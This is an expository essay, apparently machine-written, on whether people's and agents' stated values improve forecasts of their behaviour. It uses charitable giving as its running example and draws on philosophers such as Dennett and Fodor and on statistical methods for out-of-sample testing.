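# Do stated values help predict what agents do?

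## What it means to predict behaviour from stated values

People explain each other's behaviour by what they care about. They might say that a woman gives to the food bank because she cares about the poor, or that a man stays in a dull job because he wants security. Psychologists call such broad goals and standards values, and much of social science assumes that they lead to behaviour. Gould, Moreno Soares and colleagues (2023) reviewed 134 theories in *The role of value(s) in theories of human behaviour* and found that values and closely related concepts made up about a third of the 2,232 concepts. A narrower question is whether someone who knows an agent's stated values can predict its actions more accurately than someone who knows only its past actions, circumstances or physical state. The agent is usually a person, though researchers now ask the same question about AI language models.

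Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether Maria, a 45-year-old teacher, will give money to charity in the coming year, and how much. Maria says in a questionnaire that helping people in need is among the most important things in her life. Her bank records show that she gave €200 last year, close to the €216 that the average Dutch household gave in 2015, according to *Values of Philanthropy* (Bekkers, 2018), a lecture by a Dutch sociologist of giving. The forecaster can also find out her circumstances, including her income, her age, whether she goes to church and how many charities write to her. A laboratory could also scan her brain to measure how it responds when she, or a charity, gains money. These four kinds of information overlap, which makes it hard to work out how much her stated values add to the forecast once the other three are known.

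### Values and their neighbours

A value is a broad goal or standard that an agent treats as important across many situations. Maria's concern for people in need is a value if it also affects how she votes and what work she chooses, and not only what she does at Christmas. Her questionnaire answer is a stated value. An inferred value is one that an observer attributes to an agent because it fits the agent's choices. For example, a neighbour who has watched Maria spend her Saturdays at the food bank might attribute the same concern to her without asking.

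Researchers can compare people's stated values with their choices. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, Nezlek gave 1,655 university students a short test in which they divided points between themselves and another person, then used their choices to classify them as prosocial, individualist or competitive. The prosocial students gave higher ratings to benevolence and universalism, two of the ten values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, so choices and stated values agreed on average. But the prosocial students also scored higher on conformity, so a generous choice may come from a wish to do what others expect.

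An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing or act, so it is narrower than a value. Maria may value helping but think poorly of charities because she suspects they spend the money on offices. An intention is a plan to act, such as giving €50 to the food bank by March. Much research on giving uses the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, perceived social pressure and a sense of being able to act feed into an intention, which leads to the act. White, Starfelt Sutton and Zhao (2023), in *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour*, pooled 104 studies that applied this theory to donations of blood, organs, time and money. They added a moral norm, which is a person's sense that she ought to give. A moral norm is closer to a stated value than anything else in the theory, but it still concerns one kind of act.

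A habit is a behaviour that a familiar setting triggers with little thought. Maria puts coins in the collection basket on Sundays because the basket comes round. Habit is one reason why past giving repeats itself, but it is not the same as past giving, because a standing order at the bank repeats a gift just as reliably without any habit. A trait is a stable tendency in how a person feels and acts, such as a readiness to feel sympathy. A person can have a trait without valuing it. Maria, for example, might be easily moved and regard this as a weakness.

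The behaviour also needs a careful definition. Bekkers defines philanthropy as a non-coerced transfer of resources to a collective enterprise through a formal organisation. He drops the older phrase "for the public good" because research should establish whether people give out of concern for the public good (he suspects that often they do not). If only gifts made out of concern for others counted as giving, caring values would predict giving by definition, and the prediction would be uninformative.

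Someone who wants to look generous can overstate both her values and her gifts, and the two answers will then agree even if neither is true. This matters because most knowledge about individual giving, Bekkers says, comes from what people tell surveys and from what students do with money that experimenters give them. His group checked survey reports of donations and found them fairly accurate, but White and colleagues found few studies of later giving that used an objective record. *Searching for Prosociality in Qualitative Data* tried to avoid the problem of overstatement by looking for signs of charitable donors in material ostensibly collected for other purposes.

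### What a correlation is worth

Suppose a thousand people rate how important helping is to them, and a year later a researcher adds up what each of them gave. The correlation between the ratings and the amounts given is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two follow a straight line. At 1, you could calculate each person's giving exactly from their rating. At 0, a straight line through the data doesn't help you predict one from the other. A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings tend to give less. White and colleagues found that later giving had an average correlation of 0.21 with attitude, 0.24 with moral norm and 0.42 with intention.

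Researchers often convert a correlation into a "share of variance explained". A forecaster who knows nothing about individuals can do no better than guess the average gift for everyone. The variance is the average of the squared errors in those guesses. Squaring stops guesses that are too high from cancelling out those that are too low. If the forecaster then uses the best-fitting line to raise the guess for people who rate helping highly and lower it for the rest, the average squared error shrinks. The proportion by which it shrinks is the share of variance explained. This share equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9 per cent of the variance. "Explained" here refers only to the reduction in error, not to why anyone gave.

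For Maria alone, 9 per cent is very little. If the typical error was €100 when the forecaster guessed the average, it falls to about €95. A charity with ten thousand addresses may see it differently. If both ratings and gifts follow a bell curve, about 60 in every 100 people in the upper half on the value will also be in the upper half on giving, against 40 in every 100 from the lower half, and that could well justify sending the two groups different letters. (Real gifts do not follow a bell curve. A few people give very large sums, and a handful of them can move a correlation a long way.)

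How much variance a study explains depends partly on whether it predicts intentions or behaviour. Van Der Linden surveyed 143 people and accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the variance in their intention to give. White and colleagues, using intention and the sense of being able to act, accounted for 18.5 per cent of the variance in later giving. Van Der Linden's figure comes from predicting one questionnaire answer from other answers in the same questionnaire, which is much easier than predicting a gift. Studies that follow people up also tend to lose participants. Smith (2007) had 227 respondents for the analysis of intentions and only 67 who reported, four weeks later, what they had given.

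A forecast also needs to be tested on cases that were not used to build it, which statisticians call an out-of-sample test. Otherwise it can seem accurate because it fits chance patterns in the sample, which don't help predict what anyone else will do. This is easiest to see in a small study. In *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, 31 participants could donate any part of 600 coins, and on average they gave 280. The amount correlated at 0.61 with how important they said the charity was to them. That is equivalent to 37 per cent of the variance, a large share, although a rating of one charity is an attitude and not a broad value. The researchers then entered several predictors at once, including empathic concern, knowledge of the charity and everyday giving. But with 31 people, even five columns of random numbers would, on average, appear to explain about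 17 per cent of the variance in gifts.

"New cases" can mean new people or a later time, and the forecast about Maria concerns a later time. In the studies that White and colleagues pooled, intention correlated with giving at 0.53 when the follow-up was shorter than about two months and at 0.33 when it was longer. The short and long studies involved different people, so these figures do not show how one person's intention fades. They are still a reason to distrust a rule tested over a few weeks and then applied to a whole year.

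### Correlating, adding and causing

Writers on values often confuse three claims: that stated values correlate with behaviour, that they improve a forecast that already uses other information, and that they cause behaviour. Stated values can correlate with behaviour without improving such a forecast, and they can improve it without causing the behaviour.

Even if people who rate helping more highly do give more, asking Maria how highly she rates it may not improve a forecast of her giving. The €200 she gave last year already reflects whatever concern she has, and if people mostly repeat what they did before, her answer adds nothing. Research on religion provides an example. *Generosity and Philanthropy* (Bekkers and Wiepking, 2007), a review of almost 500 studies, reports that people to whom religion matters more give more to religious causes, but mainly because they go to church more. A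 forecaster who has the attendance figures therefore gains little by asking about the importance of faith. In another study in the review, a positive link between religiosity and giving to secular causes turned negative once researchers took account of trust and membership in organisations.

Even if Maria's answer improves the forecast, her values may have no influence on her giving. Some people get many more requests for money than others, and Bekkers and Wiepking point out that most studies of who gives do not take this into account. One Dutch survey in their review traced the larger religious gifts of Protestants to more frequent requests and stronger social pressure. If people who say they care about others also tend to live among people who ask them for money, their stated values will improve any forecast that leaves out the number of requests. If only the requests affect Maria's giving,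 taking her off mailing lists would change how much she gives, but persuading her to care more would not.

Of the three claims, the causal one does not guarantee the other two. Maria may have set up a standing order three years ago entirely because she cares about the poor. Her values then cause this year's gift, but a forecaster who can see the standing order can't predict the gift any better by learning about her values. A cause can even be uncorrelated with its effect. If caring people tend to choose badly paid work, their values increase their giving but their lower salaries reduce it, and the two effects may cancel out across the population.

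Which claim matters depends on the purpose. A fundraiser deciding whom to write to needs stated values to improve predictions of who will give, whether or not those values cause the giving. A school that hopes to raise more generous adults needs to know whether the value causes giving. To find out, someone has to change the value, keep everything else the same, and see whether giving changes.

### What stated values have to beat

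The usual alternative is a behavioural baseline, a forecast made only from past behaviour and circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives an example, which it connects with the philosopher Daniel Hutto, in which John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He may have used folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting conduct by mental states such as beliefs and desires, and reasoned that she wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest. Or he may just rely on the fact that most drivers stop at red lights. The forecast is the same either way, so its success cannot count in favour of folk psychology. For Maria, the equivalent rule is that people who gave last year will give about as much this year. The 18.5 per cent reported by White and colleagues does not show that psychological measures beat this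 rule, because the calculation left out past giving. A fair comparison makes two forecasts of the same new cases, one with the stated value and one without, and measures the difference in their errors.

The other rival is the physical model, which forecasts behaviour from the agent's physical state or mechanism. For a person, this means brain activity in practice. The results so far are modest. *Neural reward related-reactions to monetar gains for self and charity are associated* found that adolescents with a stronger response to their own winnings in a reward area of the brain gave somewhat less to charity. The correlation was −0.175, or about 3 per cent of the variance. Their response to the charity's winnings showed no clear link with giving. In *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, activity in a reward area correlated with people's average rate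 of donation at 0.311, but it was recorded while they were making those donations, and a forecast needs a measurement taken beforehand.

A full enough description of Maria's brain might leave nothing for her stated values to add, so a weak scanner result does not show that the physical model is weak in principle. But nobody has such a description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and part of the appeal of this approach is that it does not require a full physical description.

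There may be no single answer for all agents and all behaviour. White and colleagues found a weaker link between intention and action for gifts of money than for gifts of time, so even within charity, the result for one kind of giving does not carry over to another. The behavioural baseline is strongest where an action recurs under steady conditions, as Maria's Sunday coins do. If she inherits a fortune in June, her record of small gifts becomes a poor guide to what she will do with it, and her account of what matters to her may be among the better evidence available. A longer time span could favour either predictor, since last year's gift should predict next month's giving better than her giving at 65, but her values may also have changed by then. The evidence is different again for an AI language model, which has no income or bank records but whose developers can inspect its internal activations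 directly.

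## Philosophical arguments about whether attributing values helps prediction

Philosophers have argued mostly about whether attributing beliefs and desires helps prediction, and they treat values as broad, lasting desires. If attributing desires never helped, attributing values would not help either. But attributing desires could be useful even if attributing values is not. Folk psychology might work because people are good at guessing what others believe and intend at the moment, while knowing their broad values adds nothing.

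### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies of prediction, which Dennett calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then uses the laws of physics to work out what will happen. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner uses a modest version of this strategy. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the predictor then has to return to the physical stance.

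To use Dennett's intentional stance, you first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. For beliefs, you start with every truth that is relevant to the agent's interests and available from its experience, and you attribute a false belief only when you can explain how the agent came by it. For desires, you start with survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain, procreation and entertainment, then add whatever the agent believes is a means to these.

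None of these steps requires the predictor to ask the agent anything. A forecaster who followed them for Maria, the teacher, would assume that she wants comfort and has a fairly accurate idea of her pension, and might predict that she gives nothing. Her statement that helping people matters to her is useful because it corrects this default prediction.

Dennett thinks that what people say about their desires is informative but also distorts them. Nobody could guess that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless the diner said so. But having to put a desire into words also makes people more exact than they were. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Once the customer has named a number, he has an interest in getting exactly that many, because he wants to keep his word. A questionnaire that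 makes Maria rate the importance of helping on a scale from 1 to 6 may likewise attach a number to a concern that had none before.

Predictions from the intentional stance are coarse. Dennett concedes that it can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use, though it may predict that the politician will side with the unions against his party. In chess, it rarely picks out a single move, but by his rough estimate it rules out ninety per cent of the legal ones.

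### The Martian who needs only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that Martians might be such good physicists that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle. They would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. If they had no need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, perhaps we have them only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

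Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern even though all their predictions come true. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. They miss the pattern if they do not see that indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

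He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both observe Mrs Gardner answering the telephone. She says that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and that he should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate many events the human knows nothing about, including the car braking at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. A Martian without the intentional stance would find the human's success inexplicable.

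In the contest, the human predicts with far less effort than the Martian, but no more accurately. If the car were going to crash at the junction, the Martian would know and the human would not. The stockbroker case is harder to dismiss, though a Martian with that much computing power could also calculate what would happen if the broker moved his fingers differently, or if another broker made the call. He could run thousands of these variations and find that the market behaved the same way in each. But he would still lack a concept, such as "an order for 500 shares", that would let him identify which variations belong together before he ran them.

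The Martian can therefore forecast what will happen, but it lacks the generalisation. Dennett accepts that values add no accuracy to a forecast that already contains the complete physics. In a later paper he wrote that physical predictions are better than design predictions, which are better than intentional ones, but that the better predictions usually require too much computation. Every actual forecaster, like the human at Mrs Gardner's window, has limited information, and the open question is how much values add to it.

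### What makes a pattern real

In a later paper, *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that the patterns are more than conveniences for limited minds. He begins with a grid of 900 dots that a computer printed in ten rows, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones, and so on. Sending this picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but sending the rule takes far fewer. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that no shorter description can reproduce.

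A pattern can be real even if it has many exceptions. Suppose nine of the 900 dots are the wrong colour. Picking out one position among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the nine exceptions adds about 90 bits to the rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions one at a time takes about 2,200 bits, more than the 900 needed to send the whole picture. But an efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 730 bits, so using the pattern still saves some bits. If half the dots are wrong, the stripes are gone and no code saves any bits on average.

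Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off in steps. A cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three switches on, and any other cell switches off. This rule alone determines each step, so anyone who applies it can predict the next one perfectly. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from roughly ten trillion of these cells. An observer who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict White's next move by looking for the best one, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells through several hundred thousand steps. The observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, while the full calculation would always be right.

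This partly answers the charge that beliefs and desires exist only for limited observers. Whether a set of data has a shorter description is a fact about the data, even though observers need that description because of their limits.

However, the test is easy to pass, because a description only has to be shorter than the raw data. Many descriptions of Maria's giving are shorter than her bank records, including "She gives about €200 every December", which mentions no values. Her values are worth including in the forecast only if they shorten the description further, which means that stating them must take fewer bits than they save in listing the exceptions. Dennett compares folk psychology with physics, which is too laborious, and with astrology, which does not work. He does not compare it with a forecast based only on past behaviour, so *Real Patterns* leaves open whether attributing values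 would improve on one.

Dennett also allows that two competing patterns can both be real. In his example, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behavior well over the years and attribute their errors to noise, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if Brown turns out to be right, this need not show that he had the truer account of her beliefs and desires, because Jones may have made better predictions elsewhere. This is a problem for inferring values from behavior, and mathematicians have since proved a related result, that choices alone do not determine an agent's values.

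Dennett notes that a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. He draws the bolder conclusion that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. A restaurant owner can test this for the sign by changing the words and seeing whether the crowd changes. The causal claim is harder to establish for stated values, which may predict charitable gifts only because people who state those values are asked to give more often.

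### Bennett's condition

Under Dennett's first definition, even a lectern might count as an agent. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett rejects this case because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. He still counts a thermostat as a very simple intentional system.

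Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule, which he calls the unity condition. It permits talk of beliefs and wants only where they unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one sentence about a stimulus and a movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. Another animal stalks, digs, climbs and steals in response to different sights and smells. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement. They are alike only in that the animal was in a situation where it could get food, or one like it, and moved in a way that would usually have got it. Anyone who sees this can predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow", without knowing how.

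The thermostat fails this test. It closes a switch when the temperature falls below 65 degrees, and this one rule already covers its behavior, so there is nothing for a desire to unify. The lectern, which Bennett doesn't discuss, fails even more badly, since it does the same thing in every situation and its weight explains why. Dennett describes a thermostat that would do better. It sees people shivering, listens to complaints, buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. These activities have little in common except that they keep the room warm.

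Bennett treats the usefulness of attributing mental states as a matter of degree, and the same approach can be applied to values. If Maria gives only by dropping coins into a basket on Sundays, "she values helping" predicts no more than "she gives when the basket comes round". If she also works at the food bank, drives a neighbour to hospital and votes for higher benefits, the value links these actions in a way that a record of her donations would not. It also suggests that if the food bank closes, she will probably find some other way to help.

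Bennett's condition is also relevant to which value to attribute. He asks whether a monkey that gives an alarm call wants its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby, or merely wants them to climb a tree. To tell, an observer must see whether the monkey also calls when climbing is not the right response to a leopard. Similarly, a wish to help and a wish to look generous lead to the same gifts when other people are watching, so to tell which wish Maria has, an observer would have to see what she does when nobody can find out.

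These arguments don't depend on what the agent says, since the monkeys and rabbit hunters in the examples say nothing. Bennett's argument supports using inferred values to predict actions, and it extends to a stated value only if the agent names the concern that in fact unifies her actions.

### A failed theory, or a successful one

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that folk psychology is a theory like any other, and a poor one. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or learning. It has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and people now apply it to fewer things than when they explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. It also fits badly with what biology and physics have established. Churchland concluded that neuroscience will eventually displace folk psychology, including beliefs and desires,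 as chemistry displaced alchemy. This view is called eliminative materialism. He calls our common-sense psychology "a radically false theory" in a sentence that van der Burg and Eardley (2000) quote at the start of *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied by pointing to how well the theory works. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he imagines that a stranger telephones from Arizona and invites him to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, the two men meet at the airport. No physicist could have predicted that meeting from the particles involved, but the host predicted it from ordinary assumptions about what people want, believe and intend. Fodor holds that such success would be hard to explain unless beliefs and desires were real states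 inside the head. Dennett disagrees with this last step because he thinks an orderly pattern in behaviour could arise from many small processes in the brain, none of which resembles a belief.

Dennett and Churchland agree that folk psychology has predicted behavior well. Dennett quotes an earlier book in which Churchland called its predictive record unsurpassed by any other theory we have. Churchland is betting on a future neuroscience. Dennett points out that a complete neuroscience is bound to account for more of the variance than folk psychology does, but it may be so much work to use that few people would switch. Churchland also concludes that beliefs and desires don't exist, and showing that folk psychology is false would not be enough to establish this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we might have reasons for accepting beliefs and desires that do not depend on whether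 folk psychology is true.

Fodor's example may not show that knowing people's values helps predict what they do. The host predicted Fodor's arrival from a stated intention, including a day and a flight time. He didn't know what Fodor valued and didn't need to. He could also have relied on a simple generalisation, that people who accept an invitation and name their flight usually turn up, just as a driver can rely on others to stop at red lights. Someone could accept everything Fodor says about everyday prediction and still doubt that asking people about values such as honesty or security would improve it.

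Churchland and Fodor both assume that folk psychology is an empirical theory, and Van der Burg and Eardley object to that assumption. If folk psychology is some other kind of practice, its failures as a theory matter less, but its popularity is also weaker evidence that it predicts well.

### Do people really predict each other this way?

In *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, Morton (1996) accepts that people know a good deal about what others can and will do. But he denies that when people decide how to act, the information they use about others consists mostly of predictions of specific actions.

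Much of social life, he argues, does not need such predictions. In one example, Arthur wants to please Zenaida, who spends hours making reeds for her bassoon, so he has a carpenter build her a stand for the work. He does not know where she will put it or how often she will use it, only that she will be pleased. In another, Yolanthe and Bruno have agreed to meet at the railway station, but a strike stops the trains. She knows that he likes high places and that he knows she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura above the gorge. She has a good reason to go, but she would not be at all surprised if he did not come.

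Morton gives three reasons why prediction from mental states is hard. First, any desire can lead to any action, given suitable beliefs and other desires. Someone who wants to leave a building may avoid the front door because she thinks it will set off a bomb. Second, people predict each other's predictions. If Rosemary wants a parking space, she can't know whether Basil will rush for it without knowing what he thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she thinks. Third, people care about each other's motives. A gift of $10,000 is worth less to someone who takes it as a sign of contempt, so what people want can change while they are deciding.

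He suggests that people cope by first narrowing the options. They look for outcomes that everyone involved would regard as standard, drop those they can't expect the others to help bring about, and choose among the rest. The expectations they form about others are by-products of the decision rather than its starting point.

One of his models is especially hard to reconcile with the argument that folk psychology must be accurate because it is popular. He imagines a community whose members often face situations in which two people do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. They classify each other's states of mind as A or B, cooperate with anyone they think is in state A and cheat the others. They also believe that people in state A usually cooperate. This belief may be false, because what a person does depends on how she classifies her partner and not on her own state. But as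 long as people often think their partners are in state A, they prosper and don't have to give up the belief. People could likewise keep calling each other caring, as a signal about whom to cooperate with, even if the description predicted little about what a person would do.

The difficulties with prediction that Morton describes are greatest when two people are each trying to anticipate the other. His argument applies less well to a charity forecasting donations, because Maria is not trying to outguess the charity, and the charity only needs to be right on average about thousands of people.

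Andrews (2015), in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, makes a related case from psychology. She lists ten methods by which people understand one another, including stereotypes, the situation, generalisations from past behaviour, norms, traits, moods and goals. Attributing beliefs and desires is only one of the ten, and she thinks people need it for prediction mainly in unusual circumstances. In a grocery shop, for example, you expect others to take a basket or trolley, or just look around, but not to sing an aria. You know this from the norms of shops, not from anyone's state of mind. Among the other philosophers she cites, Heidi Maibom emphasises social structures and Victoria McGeer emphasises shared norms.

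Andrews argues that if people relied on causal models of each other's minds, their predictions would be more specific than they are. This is not very convincing, because a causal model also gives vague predictions when information is missing, as in weather forecasting. Andrews herself allows that you could predict what a shopper will buy if the shopper told you what she was cooking that evening. The shopper's statement adds information that norms cannot provide, although it again reports an intention rather than a value.

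Andrews's account of what explanations do matters more for the question about stated values. Someone who arrives late for a meeting and blames the traffic is then under pressure to allow for traffic next time, so the excuse changes both what colleagues expect and what the person is likely to do. Andrews describes a spiral in which a failed prediction prompts an explanation, the explanation creates a new expectation, and people try to live up to it. McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki also stress that explanations regulate behavior in this way.

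If they are right, a stated value can predict behaviour partly because the agent has stated it. Maria's colleagues hear her say that she cares about the poor and expect her to contribute to the Christmas collection, and she does. Similarly, Dennett's customer became committed to a number of beans by naming it. Such predictions would be good, but they would depend on who had heard the statement, so an anonymous questionnaire might predict behaviour much less well than a remark in the staff room.

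### Is "valuing" a description or a judgement?

A forecaster who relies on someone else's account of Maria's values has a further problem, because the account may depend on what that observer approves of. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, discusses two surveys by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder. In one, people read about a man called George. In the first version, he believes he ought to favour his own race, but he feels drawn to treat people equally, feels guilty about his racism and wishes he could get rid of the egalitarian urge. In the second, he believes in equality, but he feels drawn to racism, feels guilty about treating people equally and wishes the racist urge would go away. If valuing were purely psychological, people should have judged the two cases alike, but they tended to say that the first George values racial equality and that the second does not value racial discrimination.

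The other survey used a story about Susan, who was religious as a child and is now an atheist. She thinks sex before marriage is acceptable, but still feels guilty about wanting it and would like the guilt to stop. Members of a Mormon Bible study group said she values abstaining, but people in a Manhattan park who read the same story did not.

Knobe and Roedder conclude that the everyday concept of valuing is partly moral, so we more readily say that someone values a thing if we think it is good. Kauppinen accepts the pattern of answers but argues that it arises because people make sense of others by assuming that they are mostly rational and mostly care about what is good. When George's feelings conflict, readers fill in a background that settles the conflict in favour of the good. They may imagine that his sympathy for people of other races is deep and that his racist principles remain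 from his upbringing. On this view, valuing is a purely psychological state, and readers disagree about Susan because they imagine different psychologies for her.

The two explanations have different consequences for prediction. If Knobe and Roedder are right, "Susan values abstinence" partly describes the speaker. Two observers could agree on every fact about her mind and still disagree about whether she values abstinence, and their disagreement would not help a forecaster predict what she will do. A careful forecaster would then avoid the word "values" and ask separately about her beliefs, motives and guilt. Self-reports might also be less useful. If Maria's statement that she values helping partly expresses the view that helping is good, almost everyone could truthfully say the same, and the statement would do little to distinguish people who give from people who don't.

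If Kauppinen is right, the attribution is a guess about Susan that later events can prove right or wrong. The Bible study group should expect her new opinions to weaken, and the people in the park should expect her guilt to fade. Assuming the best of people could even improve forecasts if most people recognise basic moral truths, as Kauppinen believes. It would make forecasts worse when the observer and the person observed have different ideas of the good.

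### Which of these disputes data could settle

No experiment will decide whether the Martian misses something real, because Dennett and his critics expect exactly the same events and disagree about how to describe them. Brown and Jones are in a similar position if they have predicted equally well. A longer record might show that one of them predicts better, but Dennett argues that it need not.

Churchland's forecast would be confirmed if a model of the brain predicted everyday behavior better than any account based on beliefs and desires, and was practical to use. The modest results of brain scans so far do not refute the forecast, since he set no date for it.

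The disputes that bear most directly on stated values are easier to test. Bennett's condition suggests that values should help most when an agent can no longer use its usual means, so researchers could compare forecasts made with and without stated values after, say, a charity closes. Andrews's view suggests much the same, because people can rely on habit and norms until something unusual happens. Testing her claim about regulation would require an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the participants state their values in front of people they know and the other half state theirs in private. If stating a value creates a commitment, the first group should afterwards act more in line with what they said.

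Testing Morton's and Andrews's claims about ordinary practice would require a different study. Researchers could give observers varying combinations of a person's past behaviour, social role and stated values, and record which of these the observers use and which make their predictions more accurate. The two may well differ, since people could rely on stated values that add little and ignore past behaviour, which research on attitudes has found to be a strong predictor, or they could ignore stated values that would improve their predictions.

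For the concept of valuing, Kauppinen proposes asking the same readers what else they assume about George, such as whether he feels bad when he sees someone of another race in pain. If Kauppinen is right, readers who assume such things should be much more likely to say that George values equality. He would prefer interviews to fixed questions, since each reader may imagine a different background. To learn whether these attributions help prediction, researchers would have to ask observers with opposed moral views to forecast what real people, not fictional characters, will do.

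## How to test whether values add predictive power

Researchers can test both Bennett's and Andrews's ideas by comparing the errors of forecasts made with and without stated values. Much published work on "predicting" behaviour doesn't forecast future outcomes. As *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* points out, researchers often say that one thing predicts another when they have only fitted a formula to data they already had.

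### The basic test

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a questionnaire about values would improve its forecasts of what 1,000 donors will give this year. It sends the questionnaire in January, before any of those gifts, because having just given may lead people to rate helping more highly. Being asked could also affect giving, if Andrews is right that people try to live up to what they have said. The charity can check this by leaving a random group of other donors unasked and comparing what the two groups give.

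When the year is over, the charity picks 500 of the donors at random and uses their data to build the behavioural baseline, with a formula such as

later gift = a + b × past gift

A computer chooses the numbers a and b that minimise the squared errors for those 500 people. A serious baseline would also include income, age, the number of requests each donor received and anything else the charity already knows, since almost any predictor looks useful next to a weak baseline. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) give the example of a study that used brain scans, genes and behaviour at 14 to predict which of 692 adolescents would binge drink at 16. The forecasts were right 70 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent by chance. But the researchers had left out smoking at 14 because it was too powerful a predictor. It correlated with later binge drinking at 0.75, so asking the teenagers whether they smoked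 would have worked almost as well.

The charity then adds the value:

later gift = a + b × past gift + c × stated value

The computer re-estimates all three numbers. Statisticians call the two formulas nested because setting c to zero in the longer one gives the shorter one. The longer formula therefore can't fit the 500 donors any worse, and it will almost always fit them slightly better, even if random numbers replace the stated values.

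The charity therefore applies both formulas, unchanged, to the other 500 donors. For each donor, it subtracts the longer formula's squared error from the shorter formula's. The average difference is the incremental predictive value. To estimate how much this average could vary by chance, the charity can draw 500 names at random from the same 500, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and do this several thousand times. If the middle 95 per cent of the results all lie above zero, the charity has good evidence that the questionnaire improved the predictions.

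If a study is too small to set aside half its participants for testing, researchers can use cross-validation. They divide the participants into, say, ten groups, build the formulas using nine and test them on the tenth, then repeat until each group has been the test group once.

### A worked example

How much the value adds depends on three correlations: between past and later behaviour (r1), between the value and later behaviour (r2), and between the value and past behaviour (r12). A straight-line formula with both predictors explains this share of the variance in later behaviour:

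R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

In an invented example, past giving correlates with later giving at 0.5, the stated value correlates with later giving at 0.3, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.4. Past giving alone explains 0.5², or 25 per cent, of the variance in later giving, and the stated value alone explains 9 per cent. Together they explain (0.25 + 0.09 − 0.12) / 0.84, or 26.2 per cent, so adding the stated value to past giving raises the explained variance by 1.2 percentage points.

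The gain is small because the record of past gifts already contains most of the predictive information in the value. If the value were related to later giving only through its link with past giving, it would correlate with later giving at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. The actual correlation is 0.30, so only the remaining 0.10 is new. Squaring that 0.10 and dividing by 0.84 gives the 1.2 points.

Now suppose the donors' lives or the way the charity works changes, so that past giving correlates with later giving at only 0.2, while the other two correlations stay the same. The value then adds 5.8 points.

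| Invented case | Past behaviour alone | Value alone | Both | Gain from the value | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 25.0% | 9.0% | 26.2% | 1.2 points | about 490 |
| Changed setting | 4.0% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 5.8 points | about 125 |

The value predicts equally well in both cases. It adds more in the changed setting because the record of past gifts is less useful there. The value and the record together predict much less well than before.

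The last column shows how many people a study needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number is roughly 7.85 × (1 − R²) divided by the gain, plus a few. These figures fit those in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016), which measures the gain as a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two things after allowing for a third. It finds that, with a perfectly measured control, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 takes about 80, 200 or 800 people. The partial correlations in the invented example are 0.24 and 0.13.

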